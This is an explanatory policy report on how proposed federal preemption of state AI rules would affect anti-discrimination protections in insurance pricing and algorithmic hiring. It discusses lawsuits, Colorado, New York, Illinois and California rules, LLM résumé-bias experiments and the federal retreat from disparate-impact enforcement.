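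In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall allowed one claim to proceed, for disparate impact under the part of the federal Fair Housing Act that covers services connected with the sale of a home. She had to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations at that stage, so she made no finding of bias. In February 2024 another judge noted that the plaintiffs did not know whether the alleged tools existed and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". Two years later the parties were still exchanging evidence, and the request for a class action was pending, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*.

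The moratorium would not have affected this suit, which rests on federal law. State Farm argued that the McCarran-Ferguson Act barred the suit, but Kendall found that the Fair Housing Act reinforced Illinois' own ban on racial discrimination by insurers. She left open whether her finding might change as the case developed. A challenge to prices could be harder to win. In a 1999 disability case, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois warned against making judges decide whether insurance terms are actuarially sound, since that is the work of state regulators. The Fair Housing Act also does not protect drivers from biased car insurance prices.

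The Consumer Federation has concentrated on car insurance, which nearly every state requires drivers to buy. In 2015 it compared large insurers' quotes for a good driver across the country. Premiums were about 70% higher in ZIP codes where more than three-quarters of residents were Black than in those where fewer than a quarter were, after adjusting for income and population density. In 2023 it found that quotes for minimum coverage for drivers with clean records averaged $1,012 a year with poor credit and $470 with excellent credit.

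These studies show what insurers charge, but not whether the prices match the cost of claims, which is the point in dispute. ProPublica and Consumer Reports came closer to testing this in 2017, when they compared premiums with insurers' payouts in four states. They found that some insurers charged as much as 30% more in minority neighborhoods than in other areas with similar accident costs. But they used averages for whole ZIP codes, so they could not test individual factors such as credit. Insurers hold the data that could settle the dispute. In a 2020 paper, the center complained that insurers' trade associations dismissed the Consumer Federation's findings while refusing to provide that data.

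The Consumer Federation is cautiously interested in telematics, which prices insurance using data on how people drive. In a 2021 report, it argued that this data could replace credit scores and other economic factors, but that insurers keep the formulas secret and regulators should test them for bias. For example, a program that penalizes driving late at night could raise prices for night-shift workers, however well they drive. The report did not measure telematics prices by race.

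In 2020 The Markup, a news organization working with Consumer Reports, found a different problem in data that Allstate had filed in Maryland, covering about 93,000 policyholders. Allstate had calculated new prices based on risk but planned to move customers toward them at different speeds. Customers who already paid the most could see increases of up to 20%, while increases for others were capped at 5%. Customers due a reduction would get almost none of it. Maryland had rejected the plan as discriminatory.

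Charging drivers more because they are used to high bills is actuarially unfair. The investigation is good evidence that an insurer proposed to do this, since it used the company's own figures, but it does not establish racial bias. The investigation also shows what state authority can achieve, because Maryland obtained the data and blocked the plan.

### Colorado's law and New York's circular

ThinkAdvisor's *Let States Regulate Insurance AI, Industry Group Says* (2025) noted that Colorado and New York developed some of the earliest rules on insurers' use of AI. Colorado's 2021 law applies to both pricing and claims. It covers outside consumer data, such as credit scores, occupation and court records, and the algorithms that use it. Insurers may not use such data if it correlates with race or another protected trait and disproportionately harms people with that trait, to an extent that exceeds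 the data's reasonable correlation with insurance costs.

It is unclear whether the invented insurer would meet that standard. Poor credit does correlate with $120 of extra cost, so the insurer could say that the data justify its full surcharge. But a regulator who first controlled for race would find no remaining correlation and call the whole surcharge unfair. Colorado has filled in the details through rules, first for life insurers in 2023 and then for car and health insurers in 2025. The rules require insurers to oversee their models and document how they check for discrimination, but do not require Birnbaum's test.

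New York's insurance regulator issued its circular in July 2024. It covers eligibility and pricing but not claims, and it asks insurers to proceed in three steps:

1. Check whether the system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group.
2. If it does, identify a legitimate and lawful reason for the effect.
3. Search for a less discriminatory way to meet the same need.

In the example, the second group pays $72 more on average than the first, so the insurer would have to explain its use of credit and look for something better. An earlier New York rule suggests that such duties can change insurers' behavior. It allowed car insurers to price by education and occupation only if they could show that this did not unfairly discriminate. According to the center's 2020 paper, insurers then stopped using those factors. They may have found discrimination, or decided that proving otherwise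 was not worth the effort.

Colorado's law regulates algorithms directly, so the House moratorium would have blocked it unless the McCarran-Ferguson Act protected it. New York had a second defense because it presented its circular as an interpretation of existing insurance and civil rights law, which would probably have survived as generally applicable. The circular's specific instructions on testing AI systems were more likely to be blocked.

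### Defending regulators they call weak

Consumer advocates have defended the authority of state regulators while accusing them of failing to use it. Public Citizen, which criticized the 2026 House draft, picketed the NAIC's summer meeting in 2025 and asked regulators to sign an anti-corruption pledge. Hilton reported that none signed it. Birnbaum's center said in 2020 that most regulators believed they could stop proxy discrimination but had never set standards for doing so. It warned that if the states did not act, Congress and federal agencies eventually would.

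The two positions are compatible. With no federal rule on insurance prices, preemption would have replaced weak state regulation with even less. A federal minimum standard that required proxy testing would fit Birnbaum's argument at least as well as leaving regulation to the states.

The criticism limits how much harm the advocates can claim preemption would have done to consumers. More than half the states had adopted the NAIC bulletin or similar guidance by December 2025. If Birnbaum is right that the bulletin merely tells insurers to obey the law, consumers would have lost little beyond some useful paperwork if it had been blocked. Colorado and New York had more to lose, as did any state that might have copied them. In September 2025 Colorado's commissioner, Michael Conway, was still pressing the NAIC for a model law or regulation, while Ommen of Iowa thought tougher rules were premature.

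Industry groups and state lawmakers also opposed the moratorium. Insurance Journal's *Insurance Industry Rejects Proposed Moratorium on State Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025) reported that the National Association of Professional Insurance Agents wanted Congress to drop it or exempt insurance, arguing that states already regulated the industry adequately. The American InsurTech Council, which represents insurance technology firms, warned of a "dangerous vacuum in oversight". The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL) objected to its members losing the power to make policy.

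This support was for existing state regulation and did not extend to the tests Birnbaum wanted. When NCOIL considered a model law on insurers' use of AI later that year, the InsurTech Coalition, a different technology group, opposed it. The Coalition argued in *Opposition to the Proposed "Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Artificial Intelligence"* (2025) that the proposal duplicated existing safeguards.

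The December 2025 executive order divided the industry from some of its regulators. Recamara (2025) reported in *Insurers and states split over Trump AI preemption order* that America's Health Insurance Plans, the health insurers' trade association, welcomed a consistent national framework. It also cautioned against broad outside audits and against letting individuals sue. NCOIL condemned the order, and the NAIC asked the administration to reconsider it or at least affirm state authority over insurers' AI. Birrane, by then back in private practice, expected the order to have little effect on state rules aimed only at insurance. The main trade associations for property, life and mutual insurers did not respond to requests for comment.

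## Hiring algorithms: the state laws at stake and the evidence of bias

Rejected job applicants can sue under federal discrimination law, whereas drivers have no federal regulator to complain to about a biased premium. What applicants would lose from a ban on state AI rules therefore depends on how much protection state law adds and whether anyone still enforces the federal statutes.

### From a score to a legal claim

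A screening tool can disadvantage a racial group without any data on race. Suppose a warehouse company trains software on its longest-serving employees, most of whom live near the site, and the software learns to favor applicants with short commutes. If the nearby neighborhoods are mostly white, the software will reject Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants.

If a hiring tool passes 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants, the ratio of the Black pass rate to the white pass rate is 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of disparate impact, so the tool would have to pass at least 24% of Black applicants to meet the rule. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four agencies adopted in 1978.

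A ratio of 0.70 does not prove unlawful discrimination. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in seven with 100 applicants in each group, but less than once in 100,000 times with 1,000 in each. A ratio above 0.80 does not rule out discrimination, since a smaller gap can still be statistically significant when thousands of people apply.

The ratio is also relevant only to the first of three steps in a Title VII case, where applicants must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, applicants can still win by identifying an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. For example, the warehouse company might have evidence that people with short commutes stay longer. Applicants could answer that asking about reliable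 transport predicts retention just as well.

### State and local rules on hiring software

Colorado's 2024 AI act was the broadest of these laws, and Colorado weakened it although Congress had not preempted it. The state postponed the act's effective date from February 2026 to June 30, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The AI developer xAI sued in April. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14.

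According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), Colorado's new law eliminates the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also drops annual impact assessments, but companies must still keep records and disclose their use of software that materially influences important decisions. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law also voids contract terms that would make one party pay for the other's own discriminatory use of the software, according to Holland & Knight (2026). This provision could matter in disputes between employers and vendors.

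Colorado's replacement law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless the xAI case delays it. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended while the attorney general prepared for an October 26 hearing on detailed rules. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, called the original "pretty aggressive", CBS News reported. A federal ban would now remove fewer protections from Colorado's applicants than the 2025 moratorium would have. Levy (2026), in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*, found that governors in other states had vetoed or derailed broad bills on bias and that legislators were returning with narrower ones.

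Illinois has the stronger rule on liability. Since January 1, 2026, an amendment to its Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in hiring and other job decisions. The amendment also bars employers from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups and requires them to tell people when they use AI for these decisions. The act covers employers with as few as one worker, while Title VII covers only those with at least 15.

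California took a similar approach with Civil Rights Council regulations that took effect on October 1, 2025. They apply the state's existing employment discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. An employer's testing for bias, or lack of it, can count as evidence in a lawsuit. Starting in January 2027, separate privacy rules will require many employers to notify applicants before using such systems.

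The House moratorium would probably have blocked the notice requirements in both states. The bans on discriminatory effects had a better chance of surviving as generally applicable law.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is almost entirely about disclosure. An employer that relies heavily on a hiring tool must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit reports ratios like the 0.70 above, but the law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. On any plausible reading, the moratorium would have blocked this law.

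Few employers appear to comply. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 published audits and 13 notices. Some of the others may not have used a covered tool, and the law lets employers decide for themselves whether it applies. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. State auditors found at least 17 potential cases of noncompliance among 32 companies where city officials had found one. The city had received only two complaints in two years, and its hotline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls.

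Losing the New York law would therefore do applicants little harm at present. But the city could enforce it better, and a federal ban on such laws would prevent that.

### Résumé experiments

Researchers test for bias by giving a model identical résumés under different names. Because nothing else changes, any consistent difference in the results must come from the name.

For *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, and gave Black men lower scores. The paper estimates that these differences would change the chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. The gap among human recruiters is similar. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline,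 Rose and Walters (2022) sent out about 83,000 applications and found that the response rate was about 2 percentage points lower for those with distinctively Black names.

Other experiments found larger effects, in different directions:

- Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that match résumés to job descriptions. White-associated names did significantly better in 85% of the comparisons, and female-associated names did so in only 11%.
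- Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between a man and a woman for 70 occupations. Over 30,800 decisions, the models chose the woman 57% of the time. When they rated each résumé separately, the difference nearly vanished.
- Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias with simple instructions. Once they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and a demand for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. The differences favored Black over white candidates and women over men.

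These results show that the bias depends on the model, the instructions and whether the software compares candidates or scores them one at a time. They do not support a general claim that hiring software favors white men, which the Economic Policy Institute's *How banning state regulation of AI harms workers* (2025) suggested when it cited a preference for résumés with white and male names. Because one tool's fairness does not establish another's, there is good reason to test each tool in the setting where the employer will use it. The rules that require such testing are mostly AI-specific state rules, which a federal ban would cover.

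The experiments have two weaknesses as evidence about actual hiring. Most tested general-purpose models that are now several generations old, rather than the products employers buy. Swapping names also cannot detect the warehouse company's problem, because its software would treat two applicants with the same commute alike, whatever their names. Conversely, the four-fifths test can miss bias against individuals that name swapping would detect. If a tool passes 30% of white applicants and a 3-point penalty for Black-sounding names leaves 27%, the ratio is 0.90, above the test's threshold of 0.80.

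### The Workday and Eightfold lawsuits

The best-known case about a commercial product is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023 under federal laws against race, age and disability discrimination.

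In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. She held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers if they had delegated screening to its software. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that its customers rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, so the group could be very large. Neither ruling required her to find that the software discriminates.

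*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, is about secrecy rather than bias. Erin Kistler and another applicant allege that Eightfold compiles profiles of job seekers and scores them from 0 to 5 for employers. They argue that the profiles and scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law, so applicants should be able to see them and correct errors. They also sued under California's own consumer reporting law. Eightfold said it used only data that candidates or its customers had provided.

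A ban on state enforcement would not have affected Mobley's federal claims or the federal claim against Eightfold. The California claim would probably have survived too, because the statute is decades old and does not single out AI. If Kistler wins, applicants would gain a federal right to see their scores, which would replace some of the protection they might lose from state notice laws.

Federal law has a gap on age, however. The federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin ruled in 2019 that outside job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute, and another appeals court had already reached the same conclusion. An older applicant in Chicago who is rejected by software therefore has to rely on Illinois law for such a claim.

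### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Civil rights groups argue that federal law is a poor substitute for state law when the federal government will not enforce it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact cases, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). The order's stated aim was to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then moved to halt its investigations of these claims, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis.

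On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's legal advisers went further. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines, including the source of the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional because they impose liability without regard to an employer's likely intent. It would change all three steps of a case:

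1. Applicants would have to show, from the start of the case, that the practice itself caused the disparity and that outside factors did not.
2. Employers would have to show only that the practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements would count as job-related unless applicants proved otherwise.
3. Applicants would always have to prove that an equally effective alternative exists, including on cost.

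Under this test the warehouse company would almost certainly win. Preferring people who live nearby is a plausible way to reduce turnover, and the company would not need data showing that it works.

The opinion binds federal agencies but not courts. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) points out that Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and that only Congress can remove it. Applicants can still sue, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that state-law claims also remain available.

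The EEOC has since begun to abandon the tools it used to find such cases. In July its Republican majority voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports that companies with at least 100 employees file on their workers' race and sex. The agency had used these reports to set priorities and guide some investigations, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026). In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, according to *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026). It also planned to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines in November, effective January 2027, but had not issued a final rule when National Law Review described the plan.

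In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, defended disparate-impact law as one of the few legal incentives for employers to check that hiring software measures what a job requires. She cited a 2021 settlement with a trucking company that had rejected women because of a test it could not link to the work, although many of them had already done such work successfully. The case did not involve AI, but an employer that buys an unvalidated score similarly lacks evidence linking it to the job.

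Burrows also contributed to a Leadership Conference collection, *Our Tech, Our Future*, in which she advised employers to test AI tools on their own data and monitor the results. Damon Hewitt, of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, argued in the same collection that state law is critical to holding technology companies accountable.

The groups are right that the federal retreat makes state law more important, because private lawsuits are expensive. But the Economic Policy Institute overstated the problem when it wrote in June 2025 that there were "no federal guardrails", since Title VII still applied. The best state substitute for the EEOC's power is the power to investigate under general civil rights statutes. The moratorium was less likely to block that power than to block notice and audit rules.

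### Do these rules push employers to balance groups?

The Office of Legal Counsel's main objection is that disparate-impact law makes employers discriminate. It argued that almost any hiring requirement affects groups differently, so the safest course for an employer is to watch the racial totals and adjust its decisions until the totals look right.

Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that throwing them out was itself racial discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

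To reach the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80, the warehouse company needs to pass only three more of every 100 Black applicants. It could do so by replacing commuting distance with a better measure of reliability, or by trying versions of the software until one produced the right ratio. Both methods would satisfy the rule, even if the software chosen the second way predicted performance badly.

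Burrows answers that the law forbids only unjustified disparities and protects every racial group equally. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), she and other former EEOC leaders added that the opinion gave no evidence that employers respond as it claims. Title VII also forbids employers from adjusting test scores or setting different passing scores by race. The *Ricci* majority said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. Testing software before using it fits that description much better than discarding results afterward.

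The objection therefore supports not treating 0.80 as a target, but it is a weak reason to abandon disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel's remedy is also hard to reconcile with the law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied disparate impact even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, and in 1991 Congress put the burden of justifying a practice on the employer.

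The Supreme Court could still accept the constitutional argument. *Ricci* left that question open, and in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) the Court limited a voting-rights law to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Burrows considers *Callais* irrelevant to hiring because it concerned deliberate race-based redistricting. If the Court disagreed, state law might not help applicants much, since the Fourteenth Amendment binds the states directly and the Court could use the same reasoning to strike down Illinois's ban on discriminatory effects. Rules that only require employers to disclose their use of AI would be safer because they do not penalize unequal results.
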